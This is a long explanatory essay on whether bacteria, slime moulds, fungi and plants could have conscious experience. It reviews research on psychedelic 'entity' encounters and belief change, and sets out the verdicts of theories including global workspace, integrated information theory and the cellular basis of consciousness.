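In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with an opening in one side. They asked one group of 34 students to write down what happened, and all but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people. In many accounts, the large triangle was a bully chasing the two smaller shapes, a couple trying to escape. The students knew they were watching cut-out shapes, but the movement alone was enough to suggest motives.

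This has a plausible evolutionary explanation. Mistaking a bear for a bush can be fatal, while the opposite mistake wastes only a little time, so it is safer to see too many agents than too few. The anthropologist Michael Winkelman, whose work Mago and colleagues build on, proposes that psychedelics strengthen this bias when what people see or hear is ambiguous.

Mago and colleagues add an explanation of how an agent produced by a person's own brain could seem to be someone else. The brain constantly predicts what it is about to sense, including the results of its own actions, and plays down whatever it predicted correctly. This is why it is hard to tickle yourself. Psychedelics make perception less predictable, so the brain's own images and thoughts come as a surprise. The brain then attributes them to a separate agent, whose form depends on the person's memories and culture. This is a theoretical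 model, not an experimental result, and Mago and colleagues take no position on whether the beings exist.

People also sense such presences without drugs. Mago and colleagues mention patients with psychosis or dementia, and evangelical Christians who learn through prayer to hear the voice of God. Drugs are therefore one of several ways to produce an experience that human brains are already capable of.

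### Elves, aliens and tiny people

DMT, the main psychedelic in the Amazonian brew ayahuasca, is especially likely to produce encounters with "entities". In the 1990s, Richard Strassman injected 60 volunteers with DMT, and half of those who received high doses reported meeting entities. In a later study, researchers interviewed people who had taken DMT recreationally, and 34 of 36 experiences included a being that seemed to exist beyond the self. But only 45 per cent of 3,778 reports posted on Reddit mentioned entities. Interviewers can ask about a presence that someone writing a post might leave out, so these figures do not provide a single rate.

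Deities and aliens were the most common entities in the Reddit reports, at 17 and 16 per cent. Reptiles, insect-like creatures, "machine elves" and jesters also appeared. In a separate survey of 2,561 people who had met an entity on DMT, 69 per cent said they had received a message and 19 per cent a prediction about the future. The most prominent emotions were love, kindness and joy, but 41 per cent had felt fear. More than half of those who had called themselves atheists before the experience no longer did so afterwards.

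Such a change of mind shows that the encounter was convincing, not that it was accurate. *Psychedelics and Consciousness* describes a "noetic" quality in these states, meaning that what people perceive feels real, often more real than everyday life. The change is also not specific to drugs. *Survey of subjective "God encounter experiences"* found that most atheists who had such an encounter stopped identifying as atheists, whether or not they had taken a drug.

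Even if strangers independently describe the same elves, the similarity may come from their similar brains rather than from real elves. Mago and colleagues point out that the geometric patterns people see on psychedelics reflect the structure of the visual system, and that nearly everyone has been cared for by other people and has met animals. The encounters also differ greatly between cultures and tend to be similar within one. This does not quite rule out real beings, which people might interpret according to their culture, but the brain's own tendencies explain both the similarities and the differences.

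People in the Chinese province of Yunnan eat the mushroom *Lanmaoa asiatica* as a delicacy. Those who undercook it sometimes see crowds of tiny people walking around the room or climbing the furniture. Doctors call these visions lilliputian hallucinations. As of early 2026, researchers had not identified the chemical responsible, which does not appear to be psilocybin. The mushroom produces the same kind of vision remarkably often, probably by triggering something that the human visual system can produce by itself. People who have lost much of their sight can also see miniature figures without eating the mushroom, in a condition called Charles Bonnet syndrome.

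Many users think the mind they encounter belongs to the drug or its source. *A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness* (Nayak and Griffiths, 2022) cites a survey in which 42 per cent of people who used psychoactive drugs had sensed an intelligence or spirit in a plant or substance they had taken. Yet Strassman's volunteers reported meeting entities after being injected with DMT, without eating any plant. People also report meeting them on ketamine, an anaesthetic that chemists invented in the twentieth century. If the mind belonged to a plant or mushroom, it would be hard to explain why a synthetic drug can produce the same kind of encounter.

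### Do psychedelics reveal that fungi are conscious?

Some people come away from a psychedelic experience believing that fungi and plants have minds. Nayak and Griffiths surveyed 1,606 people who said that such an experience had changed their beliefs. About half had taken psilocybin mushrooms and a third LSD. Respondents rated how far they agreed, at the time of the survey, that various things can have conscious experience, and how far they had agreed before and after the psychedelic experience. The table gives the percentage who agreed at least slightly.

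| Capable of conscious experience | Before | After | At the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| The respondent | 80 | 97 | 98 |
| Some insects | 33 | 57 | 60 |
| Some fungi | 21 | 56 | 62 |
| Plants | 26 | 61 | 64 |
| Natural objects, such as rocks | 8 | 26 | 29 |
| Man-made objects, such as chairs | 3 | 15 | 17 |

The increases for fungi and plants were large and had not faded when people took the survey, on average eight years after the experience. People whose experience had been more mystical reported larger changes. But respondents were recalling what they had believed years earlier, and Nayak and Griffiths had recruited people who thought their beliefs had changed, so we can't tell from the survey how often psychedelics change people's beliefs in this way.

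The first row of the table is another reason for caution. By their own recollection, a fifth of the respondents had not previously agreed that they themselves could have conscious experiences. Hardly anyone doubts this in the ordinary sense. Some may have taken "conscious" to mean something grander, such as spiritually awake, or exaggerated how much they had changed. Either would also affect the figures for fungi.

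Nayak and Griffiths considered whether people had given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They argue against this explanation because belief in free will stayed at 74 per cent, even though other studies had linked beliefs about agency to beliefs about consciousness. This is only slightly reassuring, because many people have heard that psychedelics reveal a conscious universe, while fewer probably expect them to show whether we have free will.

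A better method is to ask people about their beliefs before they take the drug as well as after. *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (2021) did this with 866 people planning to attend a psychedelic ceremony. According to Mago and colleagues' summary, participants described their beliefs a week before the ceremony, then four weeks and six months after it. They moved away from the view that everything is physical and towards panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind or something like one. The shift towards panpsychism lasted at least six months.

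This design does not rely on people's memories of their old beliefs, so it is stronger evidence that beliefs change. However, it does not show that the drug causes the change. People who sign up for a ceremony may already hope for a revelation, and they attend with others who may share their outlook. Nayak and Griffiths call for studies that give people psychedelics under controlled conditions and account for their expectations.

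Even a perfect study of this kind would only explain why people believe that fungi are conscious. An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Psilocin would activate the same receptors in a person's brain whether or not fungi had experiences, and the person would probably form the same belief. That belief is therefore almost no evidence either way. Nayak and Griffiths likewise write that their findings neither support nor undermine what people came to believe.

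### Plants and mushrooms as teachers

Many people who meet minds in plants and mushrooms do so within a tradition rather than in a one-off experience. In the western Amazon, according to Mago and colleagues, communities use ayahuasca in initiations to help people meet nature spirits, ancestors and mythological figures. Healers in the Peruvian Amazon describe certain plants as teachers that give them songs and knowledge of medicine during long periods of isolation and strict diet. In southern Mexico, the Mazatec healer María Sabina called psilocybin mushrooms her "holy children" and said that they spoke through her.

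These traditions include detailed practical knowledge. Ayahuasca, for example, works only because it combines a plant that contains DMT with another that stops the gut and liver from breaking the DMT down. The traditions also guide people through experiences that can be frightening and help them make sense of what they saw. Someone can learn a great deal from such an experience, whatever its source, such as how they feel about a grief or a quarrel.

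In these traditions, a healer who speaks of a plant's spirit may mean a being that uses the plant or watches over it, rather than that its leaves have feelings or a molecule has thoughts. Because such a being would be separate from the plant, experiments on plant tissue would not test the healer's claim, and meeting the spirit would not show that the plant itself is conscious.

Reports of these encounters can show what people experienced, how often others experience the same thing and how it affects their lives. To show that another mind was present, a report would need to contain something the person could not have known or worked out. The messages and predictions that DMT users describe could in principle do this. Researchers could record the predictions in advance and check how many came true. Success would be very surprising, but it would not show whether the information came from the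 plant, the mushroom or something else.

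## What do theories of consciousness say about organisms without nervous systems?

Theories of consciousness also rely on what people report about their experiences, though researchers collect these reports under stricter conditions than a psychedelic ceremony. They may show someone a picture so briefly that the person sees it only some of the time, then look for what differs in the brain. *Sliding Scale Theory of Attention and Consciousness/Unconsciousness* notes that the major theories depend mainly on perception, and mostly on vision. To apply such a theory to a fungus, someone has to decide which parts of it concern experience in general and which concern only human brains.

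### Theories from the human brain

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, holds that separate systems do most of the brain's work without awareness and compete for access to a "workspace" of limited capacity. Information that gets in becomes available to memory, planning, speech and other systems at once, and it is what the person experiences. Much of the evidence comes from masking, in which an experimenter flashes a word and quickly replaces it with a pattern, so that people deny having seen the word. Their brains still process it, but the activity stays fairly local. When people do see the word, activity crosses a threshold and spreads widely, which *Illuminating consciousness* (2026) calls "ignition".

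None of the three organisms has a cortex that could ignite, but Baars defined the workspace by its function. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* therefore questions whether the theory can restrict consciousness to brains, since the bloodstream also collects hormones and other signals from many sources and carries them throughout the body. The fluid in a slime mould or a mycelium does something similar, and in *E. coli* the messenger protein CheY reaches every motor. However, competition between signals seems to be missing. Blood carries all its hormones at once, and nobody has shown that one signal in a mycelium must displace others before the rest of the network can use it. If competition is essential, the theory gives no reason to attribute experience to any of the three, although an experiment on slime moulds or fungi could change that.

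Recurrent processing theory doesn't require signals to be broadcast across the brain. Signals from the eyes first travel forward through the visual areas, and later areas then send signals back to earlier ones. The theory holds that these returning signals are enough for experience. Masking seems to disrupt them, which would explain why people miss the masked picture. Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020), in *Debunking a myth*, add that researchers easily record such electrical feedback in humans and other mammals but have never found it in a plant.

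Supporters of the theory require feedback loops between sensory areas of a brain. None of the three organisms meets that condition, but only because it is defined in terms of brains. All three have feedback in a looser sense. In a slime mould, for example, the flow through a tube and the tube's width affect each other. But if any feedback loop were enough for experience, a central heating system would have experiences too, since its boiler warms the thermostat that controls it. The experiments compared brains with and without returning signals, so they cannot show whether another kind of loop would be enough.

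Higher-order theories are stricter. They hold that a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. Supporters often cite blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can guess correctly about objects there. Perhaps the brain registers the object without representing itself as seeing it.

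Higher-order theories require a conscious system to represent its own mental states. Nobody has found anything that does this in the bacterium, the slime mould or the mycelium, so the condition excludes them regardless of whether consciousness requires neurons. A bacterium's methyl groups do record something about its receptors, but only in the way a fuel gauge records something about a tank. The condition may also exclude many animals. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, object that higher-order theorists have no convincing evidence that experience requires this kind of representation.

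Damasio and Damasio start from the body instead of from vision. They think consciousness began with homeostatic feelings, such as hunger, thirst and pain, through which an organism experiences how well its body is doing. They trace these feelings to the interoceptive nervous system, which monitors the inside of the body. Many of its nerve fibres have little or no insulation, so molecules in the surrounding tissue can affect them, and parts of the system lie outside the barrier that separates most of the brain from the blood. The Damasios consider the resulting direct interaction between nerves and body the main source of feeling.

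The mixing of sensing and body chemistry would not by itself exclude a bacterium, whose sensors, regulators and metabolism all share one tiny compartment. The Damasios exclude bacteria because they claim that only a nervous system can form the images of the body that feeling requires. Thirst illustrates why such images might matter. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, note that a drinking animal feels relief many minutes before its salt balance recovers, so the feeling must follow something other than the current state of the blood. But this evidence comes from animals with nerves, so it cannot show that no other tissue could form such images. The Damasios name only bacteria and plants, but their claim also covers slime moulds and fungi.

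Rouleau and Levin (2025), in *Brains and Where Else?*, question whether minds require brains. They think minds may have come first, because many brain mechanisms also exist in cells other than neurons and are older than any brain. That is possible, but a mechanism can be much older than its current function, just as the proteins that power a bird's wings existed long before flight.

### Learning without limits

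Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka try to study consciousness without first choosing a theory of it, using a method from research on the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but they largely agree that something with a boundary, a metabolism, growth, reproduction and a few other features is alive. The chemist Tibor Gánti looked for a single capacity that requires all of these and proposed unlimited heredity, the ability to pass on variations of practically any kind.

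Ginsburg and Jablonka drew up a similar list of eight items for consciousness: making information available throughout the system, binding features into objects, selective attention, representing the world and one's own body, integrating information over time, evaluating things as good or bad, acting with a body, and distinguishing oneself from everything else. They expect most researchers to accept that a living thing with all eight is conscious, even if those researchers disagree about which are necessary. Higher-order theorists would not accept that having all eight is enough.

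Ginsburg and Jablonka think that unlimited associative learning requires all eight. For example, an insect visiting flowers can learn that an entirely new combination of colour, pattern and scent signals nectar, even if each of these alone means nothing. It can then learn that a landmark leads to the flower, and so build a chain of associations. It can also connect a signal with a reward that comes only after the signal has ended, which psychologists call trace conditioning. If the flower runs dry or a spider moves in, the insect quickly changes how it values the flower.

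Each ability requires some of the items on the list. The insect has to bind colour and scent to recognise the combination, and hold the signal in memory until the reward arrives. To learn what its own actions achieve, it must also distinguish movement it caused from movement in the world.

Birch and colleagues conjecture that this kind of learning occurs in most vertebrates, in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and in some arthropods, including honey bees and fruit flies. The evidence is still incomplete. Researchers had found several of the abilities in rats, pigeons, goldfish and bees, but usually in separate experiments, and Birch and colleagues knew of no test of second-order trace conditioning with compound signals.

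Their theory predicts that people cannot use a signal for unlimited associative learning if masking or blindsight prevents them from consciously seeing it, although simpler learning may continue. Results so far are mixed. According to *Fishnition*, Clark and Squire found trace conditioning only in people who had noticed the connection between a tone and a puff of air. Later experiments found it with masked signals, and in patients in a vegetative state, although some of those patients may have been conscious without being able to show it. *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* (2022) supports the prediction, because participants could not learn which cues meant reward and which meant punishment when they did not consciously see the cues.

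Changing an evaluation may not require much of a brain. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* describes cats without a midbrain or forebrain that slowly learned which of two tones predicted a shock, then learned the reverse when the experimenters swapped the tones. The theory concerns quick and flexible revaluation together with the other abilities, so this result does not refute it. But the result does mean that finding one of these abilities in an organism is weak evidence for the rest.

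None of the three organisms has passed these tests. Even *Paramecium*, the best candidate for associative learning in a single cell, learned to associate only one tone with one shock, and nobody has shown that it can learn a combination of signals or build a chain of associations. Birch and colleagues warn against treating such a failure as proof that an organism lacks experience, because their marker can't rule out consciousness. Jablonka and Ginsburg, for example, hold that human babies are conscious before they can display this kind of learning, because they are born with the brain organisation that evolved to support it.

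Jablonka and Ginsburg also make the stronger claim that before unlimited associative learning evolved, the world contained no integrated patterns that anything could feel or perceive. The marker alone does not support this, because they would also have to show that no simpler organisation is enough for experience. Someone who suspects that a slime mould has faint feelings would dispute that.

### Why simple conditioning is not enough

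Mallatt and colleagues argue that even well-established conditioning in a plant or a microbe would not be evidence of consciousness. They rely on experiments in which researchers cut rats' spinal cords, isolating the lower part from the brain. In one experiment, the rats received a mild shock to the leg just before a shock to the tail that makes the tail less sensitive to heat. After training, the leg shock alone made the tail slower to flick away from heat, which showed that the cord had learned to associate the two shocks without the brain.

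An isolated spinal cord can also learn from the consequences of a movement, which psychologists call operant learning. In another experiment, a rat's leg received a shock whenever it sank far enough for an electrode to touch a salt solution. Each shock made the leg jerk up, and over many cycles it stayed up for longer, which delayed the next shock. The cord could learn only this one kind of response.

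Some human evidence points the same way. In *Effects of working memory load and CS-US intervals on delay eyeblink conditioning* (2023), 11 people busy with memory tasks learned to blink at a tone without being able to say what it predicted. But *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning* (2026) found no sign of conditioning to unpleasant events in people who were unaware of what predicted them. The researchers conclude that associative learning in humans requires awareness. This is too broad, since they concede that their results may not apply to learning about rewards, and that slower bodily responses such as sweating might show something different.

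The spinal cord is therefore the more important case, but it relies on the dominant view, which Mallatt and colleagues adopt, that the cord is not conscious. People with a severed cord report feeling nothing below the injury, but their brains no longer receive signals from there. Their reports show that the person does not feel the shock, but do not strictly rule out that something in the cord does. Most researchers reasonably find that possibility far-fetched, but someone who already attributes experience to single cells will not accept the cord as a clear case of learning without experience.

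### Advanced learning and inner maps

Mallatt and colleagues propose two criteria. The first is that an organism has feelings if it can learn an entirely new behaviour that uses its whole body, as a rat does when it learns to walk to a lever and press it for food. They regard this as double evidence of emotion, because the rat is attracted to the food and later remembers it well enough to act. The leg that learned to stay up does not meet this criterion, and neither does a *Paramecium* that jerks backwards at a tone.

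Their other criterion concerns experience of the surroundings. In many animals, nerve pathways map what the senses detect, so that neighbouring points on the skin or in the visual field affect neighbouring points in the brain. Mallatt and colleagues assume that an organism with detailed maps from several senses experiences what the maps represent. They argue that it would otherwise be hard to explain why the organism spends energy making them.

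Hunting spiders show what such a map might be for. Researchers placed each spider on top of a cylinder from which it could see prey on one of two perches. To reach the prey, the spider had to climb down and choose between two paths of bent poles when it could no longer see the prey. Clear plastic around the prey contained its scent. The spiders had never encountered the apparatus, but they usually chose the correct path two to four times as often as the wrong one.

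By contrast, a cell can get through a maze without a map by following a chemical trail, even when the source is out of sight. Mallatt and colleagues cite experiments in which social amoebas and human cancer cells broke down the attractant around them as they moved. This created a new gradient ahead of the cells, which led them round corners to the source.

Mallatt and colleagues find that only vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods such as octopuses meet either criterion, and all of these meet both. They therefore classify fungi as non-conscious, however efficiently a mycelium forages. They also classify the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* as non-conscious even though it has a nervous system, so their criteria require more than neurons. A mycelium's threads form a pattern that reflects where its food is, but nobody has shown that the fungus uses this pattern to plan a route to something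 it cannot currently detect.

The agreement between the criteria is weaker evidence than it seems, because both demand abilities that animals with complex brains are most likely to have. *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* (Mallatt, 2021) also starts from the premise that organisms with such maps are conscious and states that this implies consciousness requires such maps. That does not follow, because the premise leaves open whether organisms without such maps are conscious too. The criteria give good reasons to attribute experience to a rat or a spider, but much weaker reasons to deny it to a fungus.

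### Two units that copy each other

Integrated information theory (IIT) could apply to any physical system, because it ties consciousness to how far a system integrates information rather than to the brain. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed it in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) to explain why activity in some parts of the brain goes with consciousness and activity in others does not. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, contains most of the brain's neurons, yet people can lose much of it and remain conscious. It consists largely of modules that work separately, whereas the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, interact extensively. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* explains that such interaction also rises and falls with consciousness in sleep and under anaesthesia.

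Later versions start from features that the theory's supporters find in every experience. For example, an experience is unified, since nobody sees the left and right halves of a scene as two separate experiences. It is also definite, with a particular content and nothing more. The supporters then work out what a physical system would need in order to have these features. They identify consciousness with integrated information, or Φ ("phi"), which is roughly the information a whole system specifies beyond what its separate parts specify.

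Suppose a system has two units, A and B, each either 0 or 1. At every step, each unit copies the other's previous state. If A = 1 and B = 0 now, then A = 0 and B = 1 one step earlier. Narrowing four equally likely past states to one takes two bits of information, so the whole system specifies two bits about its past.

Now consider each unit separately. A is 1 because B was 1, so the present state of A reveals nothing about what A itself was a step earlier. It could have been 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the same applies to B. The separated parts therefore specify no information about their own pasts. On the measure that Tononi and a colleague, David Balduzzi, published in 2008, the result is:

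Φ = 2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits

If each unit copied itself instead, the whole would still specify two bits, but each part would specify one bit about its own past. Φ would be 2 − (1 + 1) = 0. Both systems keep a complete record of their previous state, but the information is integrated only when the units copy each other.

The two-bit figure comes from the 2008 measure. *The Problem with Phi* points out that the calculation has changed with each version of the theory, but the basic definition has not. The current version considers what a system's state specifies about its future as well as its past. It also replaces the usual measure of information with "intrinsic information", which *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness* describes as the difference between the system's states with and without causal constraints.

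### Why a part can have what the whole lacks

On this theory, very simple things can have some experience. Mallatt lists a photodiode (a light sensor), a thermostat and a proton with its three interacting quarks. Critics consider this absurd, and some say it changes the meaning of "consciousness". Tononi has replied that common sense is often wrong. That is true, but it is no reason to believe that a thermostat has experience. The evidence from human brains shows that integration goes with consciousness in a system already capable of it, but does not establish that integration is enough for consciousness in every system.

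Simple parts can still form a whole that has no experience. Two copying pairs that are not connected to each other together specify four bits about their past, but each pair specifies two bits on its own. Cutting the system between the pairs therefore loses no information, so the group of four units has a Φ of zero. The same is true of a bag of marbles, whatever happens inside each marble.

If the pairs were weakly connected, they would still have their own experiences and the group would have none. The group might have a Φ of, say, 0.1 bits, compared with two bits for each pair. Under IIT's exclusion rule, when several systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Mallatt explains that IIT rules out a conscious beehive or crowd in this way, because individual bees or people interact far less with one another than the parts of each one's brain do.

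This means that parts of a mycelium could have experience even if the whole does not. Fukasawa and Ishii suspected that two parts of their fungus had responded to new wood more or less independently. If so, a small region, or even a single cell, might have a higher Φ than the whole network, and one mycelium could contain many tiny subjects but no overall one. Even in a slime mould, which is a single cell, the whole may not have the highest Φ.

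Nobody can calculate Φ for a real organism. The calculation requires finding the cut that loses the least information, and a system of *n* units can be cut in two in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways. That is 7 ways for four units, 511 for ten, and more than 10²⁹ for a hundred. One must then repeat the search for every smaller system inside it. A bacterium has thousands of interacting molecules, and it is unclear what should count as a unit.

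### Does the theory make plants conscious?

The plant biologist Anthony Trewavas has applied IIT to plants without calculating Φ. His 2021 paper, *Awareness and integrated information theory identify plant meristems as sites of conscious activity*, focuses on meristems, the growing regions at the tips of roots and shoots. When a meristem is cut in half lengthwise, neither half works until it has regenerated, which Trewavas considers what one would expect from integrated information. He also compares waves of calcium in the meristem with the returning signals in the brain, and concludes that a mature plant contains many connected meristems that are conscious, or at least aware.

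Losing a function when cut is poor evidence of a high Φ, which depends on how the parts affect each other's states. A pair of scissors also stops working when someone separates the blades. Like Money, Trewavas ties awareness to behaviour, which leaves open whether plants have experiences.

Mallatt, Taiz and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated information theory does not make plant consciousness more convincing*, had already replied to a similar argument by Trewavas and two co-authors, who believed that all cells are conscious and that only living things can be. But IIT attributes consciousness to some non-living systems, so the three could not use it to support their position while rejecting its implications for a photodiode. This inconsistency is real, but it does not show that plants lack experience according to IIT. A theory that attributes consciousness to a thermostat may well attribute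 it to a root tip.

### The verdicts side by side

The table shows what each theory most plausibly implies. "No" means that the organism fails the condition as the theory's supporters state it, and "no evidence" means that nobody has shown that it meets the condition.

| Theory | What experience requires, or what indicates it | Bacterium | Slime mould | Mycelium | Where the verdict comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
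| Global workspace | Competition for access to a shared workspace, then broadcast | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | The theory, if competition is essential |
| Recurrent processing | Feedback between sensory areas | No | No | No | Mostly the focus on brains |
| Higher-order | Representing one's own mental states | No | No | No | The theory |
| Homeostatic feeling | A nervous system that forms images of the body's condition | No | No | No | Partly the theory, partly the focus on animals with nerves |
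| Unlimited associative learning | Open-ended learning (a sign of experience) | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | The marker, which cannot prove absence |
| Criteria of Mallatt and colleagues | Advanced operant learning; maps from several senses | No | No | No | The criteria, if experience requires them |
| Integrated information | A local maximum of Φ | Possibly | Possibly, whole or parts | Possibly, perhaps only parts | The theory, but nobody can calculate it |

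Most verdicts in the table are negative, but the number of negative rows is a poor measure of the evidence against consciousness in these organisms. Several of the theories share a focus on brains and rely on the same human evidence, so their verdicts are not independent. Including theories that tie experience to life itself would also add rows with three positive verdicts.

Whether we should think a fungus is conscious depends more on which theory we accept than on anything the fungus does. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 10 per cent chance to theories on which a mycelium has experiences and 90 per cent to theories on which it has none. They should then think it 10 per cent likely that the mycelium has experiences. If a new experiment shows that it finds wood faster than anyone expected, that figure should hardly change, because both groups of theories are compatible with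 fast foraging. Evidence about humans could change the probabilities given to the theories, but the theories differ most about systems that cannot report anything.

*Plant sentience* (Mallatt, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) puts the burden of proof on those who attribute experience to plants, on the grounds that the claim is extraordinary. That is a reasonable rule for deciding what to believe in the meantime, but how extraordinary the claim seems depends partly on one's theory of consciousness. Someone who thinks experience needs a brain would have to give up most of what they believe about consciousness if a fungus could feel. A supporter of integrated information theory would have to revise much less, because they already accept that a photodiode may have a little experience.

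## Is every living cell conscious?

Integrated information theory attributes a little experience to a photodiode, which is not alive, whereas Arthur Reber draws the boundary at life. In *Caterpillars, consciousness and the origins of mind*, Reber (2016) recalls watching a caterpillar eat his basil plants. It seemed to choose where to bite next, how much to tear off and when to look out for predators, and he couldn't stop feeling that it was conscious. He has since developed the cellular basis of consciousness (CBC) theory with the botanist František Baluška, William Miller and others. In *The CBC theory and its entailments*, Reber, Miller and colleagues (2023) state that all living organisms are conscious and nothing else is.

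### The argument for conscious cells

Experience exists now, so it must have begun sometime. If it began with the first birds, for example, then their immediate ancestors were "dumb as rocks", and we have to explain what changed. Reber calls this the emergentist's dilemma. He thinks every theory in which brains create consciousness requires a miracle, because none can explain why experience should suddenly appear when a nervous system becomes complex enough or makes the right connections. So any starting point after the origin of life seems arbitrary to him.

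The argument also needs a reason to think the first cells had experiences. In *All living organisms are sentient*, Reber, Baluska and Miller (2022) point out that bacteria learn, form stable memories and communicate, and so solve problems. Reber and colleagues find it inconceivable that "dumb" mechanisms under genetic control could produce these abilities, since each would have had to evolve separately, and they conclude that the first cells were already conscious. According to *Sentience and Consciousness in Single Cells* (2019), awareness arose only once, and every later mind descends from that event.

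The 2016 version of Reber's theory required flexible cell walls and the ability to move, which excluded plants and fungi. Calvo, a critic, accused Reber of a bias towards animals, and Reber accepted some of the criticism. The theory now includes fungi, and Nicholas Money relies on it in his case for fungal consciousness.

Reber's group thinks most researchers overlook conscious cells because they start with human minds. These researchers list the abilities or brain structures that accompany consciousness in people, then look for them in other species until consciousness "runs out". The species least like us are bound to fail this test. The group also complains that nobody has identified what neurons have, and other cells lack, that creates experience.

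This last complaint is fair, but starting from bacteria still requires a human reference point. Reber defines pain as what an organism experiences when something damages its tissue, and treats moving away as the sign of it. We know only from our own case that pain and withdrawal occur together, and even in humans they don't always, since a patient under anaesthesia can jerk a limb without feeling pain.

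### What self-maintenance adds

A more cautious tradition links mind to the way living things are organised. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed in the 1970s that living things are autopoietic, or self-producing. Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, describes an autopoietic system as a network of processes that make components, which keep the network going and separate it from its surroundings. In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane that keeps the chemicals close enough together to react.

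Self-production alone is too weak a definition of life. A synthetic bubble can meet it if its membrane promotes the formation of more membrane, even though the bubble has no metabolism and does nothing about its surroundings. Later theorists therefore added adaptivity as a requirement. An adaptive system distinguishes conditions that bring it closer to breaking down from those that don't, and acts accordingly, as a bacterium does when it swims away from a toxin. Living systems are also precarious, because their processes run down when separated from the whole.

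The oil droplet in the maze is neither self-producing nor adaptive. A computer can shut itself down before it overheats, but a factory made its parts, and they can last for years with the power off. A bacterium falls apart unless it keeps rebuilding itself. Conditions can therefore be good or bad for the bacterium itself, whereas overheating is bad for a computer only because someone wants to use it.

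The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that this need gives every organism a concern for its own existence, and with it a point of view. Thompson asks whether the concern has to be felt. He sets out an argument that every living thing is sentient, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A system that produces and regulates itself responds to things as good or bad for it.
2. To respond in this way, it must feel attracted or repelled.
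3. Every living thing is such a system, so every living thing feels.

The second step is the weak one, because responding to sugar as something beneficial does not by definition involve enjoying it. Biologists can explain how bacteria reach sugar without assuming that the bacteria enjoy it. The argument may also count too many things as conscious. An immune system or an insect colony arguably maintains itself in the relevant sense, but few people think that either has feelings of its own.

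Thompson finds the arguments for restricting sentience to animals inconclusive too. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith rejects sentience in bacteria because what they do, and how they do it, does not seem to him to involve feeling. Thompson has watched films of bacteria and has no difficulty seeing them as feeling. Neither impression is good evidence, since people easily see motives even in moving triangles. Thompson also thinks it is legitimate to assume that life implies sentience and see whether this leads to new models and experiments. If it does, that would count in favour of the assumption.

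### Do clever cells need feelings?

Baluška, Miller and Reber (2021), who support the cellular theory, propose a mechanism in *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*. They attribute consciousness to the cell's electrically excitable membrane and internal protein fibres. They think cells with a nucleus have two "nanobrains". One is the outer membrane, which collects information through its receptors. The other is the surface of the nucleus and a nearby structure that organises some of the fibres. Together, the membrane and the vibrating fibres supposedly generate a field that helps the cell assess its situation.

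Robinson and colleagues maintain that the theory still has no plausible mechanism. Even if every physical detail were correct, the proposal would explain how a cell combines information but not why this should feel like anything. Brain-based theories have the same gap, but their supporters can at least compare people who report an experience with people who do not, which nobody can do with bacteria.

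The microbiologist Vic Norris reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. A bacterium uses only some of its components at a time, and it needs a combination that works. If it switched on its genes for rapid growth together with those for surviving stress, other cells would probably outcompete it. In *Competitive Coherence Generates Qualia in Bacteria and Other Living Systems*, Norris (2021) suggests that the cell's history and its present situation compete to determine which components become active, and that experience is inseparable from this competition. The competition is plausible, but its link to experience is an assumption. Norris ran a computer program with this kind of competition, and it learned a simple task, but he does not claim that it had experiences.

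The behaviour of bacteria is also less impressive than the theory requires. Robinson and colleagues find no convincing evidence that bacteria learn associations. Some bacteria do prepare for a change before it happens, but natural selection can explain this without any individual cell learning. If temperature and oxygen levels often change together, selection favours mutations that link the responses to them. Most of a bacterium's sensory pathways also work independently, without a shared process for making decisions. The better evidence for associative learning comes from *Paramecium* and *Stentor*, which are cells with a nucleus. By the dates that Baluška and colleagues give, such cells appeared more than a billion years after the first life, so their abilities are little evidence of what the first cells could do.

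Reber and Baluška argue that behaviour without sentience would be fixed, like a reflex, and that the earliest organisms could not have survived in a changing environment with only fixed behaviour. Mallatt and colleagues reply that these are not the only options, because cells can adjust their chemistry in complex ways without consciousness. Pla-Mauri and Solé's simple circuit for habituation is a good example, since its response depends on past events. Woodruff also rejects the theory in *Bacteria and the cellular basis of consciousness*, arguing that genetics explains chemotaxis without any need for sentience.

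Reber's view of computers weakens his argument from behaviour. He thinks minds depend on living matter, and notes that a program can beat people at poker without knowing anything about the game. But if skilful behaviour is not evidence of a mind in the program, it is hard to see why it would be in a bacterium. The difference would have to be that the bacterium is alive. The theory then depends on a link between self-maintenance and feeling, which Thompson could not establish.

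The group often uses "cognition" and "consciousness" interchangeably, which makes this gap easy to miss. Reber and colleagues now also credit cells with much more than basic experience. They write that to cooperate in a body, each cell must "know that it knows" and know that other cells know things too. Robinson and colleagues point out that experimenters have found evidence of the second ability only in humans, apes, monkeys, dolphins and crows.

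In an earlier exchange, Mallatt and Todd Feinberg objected that Reber had too little evidence that cells are conscious. Reber admitted that data were missing and offered what he called a partial remedy. His group does not seem to have published a direct reply to Robinson and colleagues. *The sensual cell* (2024), which appeared two days after their critique, extends the theory to feelings in single cells but does not answer the critique.

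### How could many small minds make one?

Much happens in the nervous system without the person's awareness. Robinson and colleagues mention reflexes, the programming of movements and responses to images that people do not consciously see. They think such processes would be impossible if every nerve cell were conscious.

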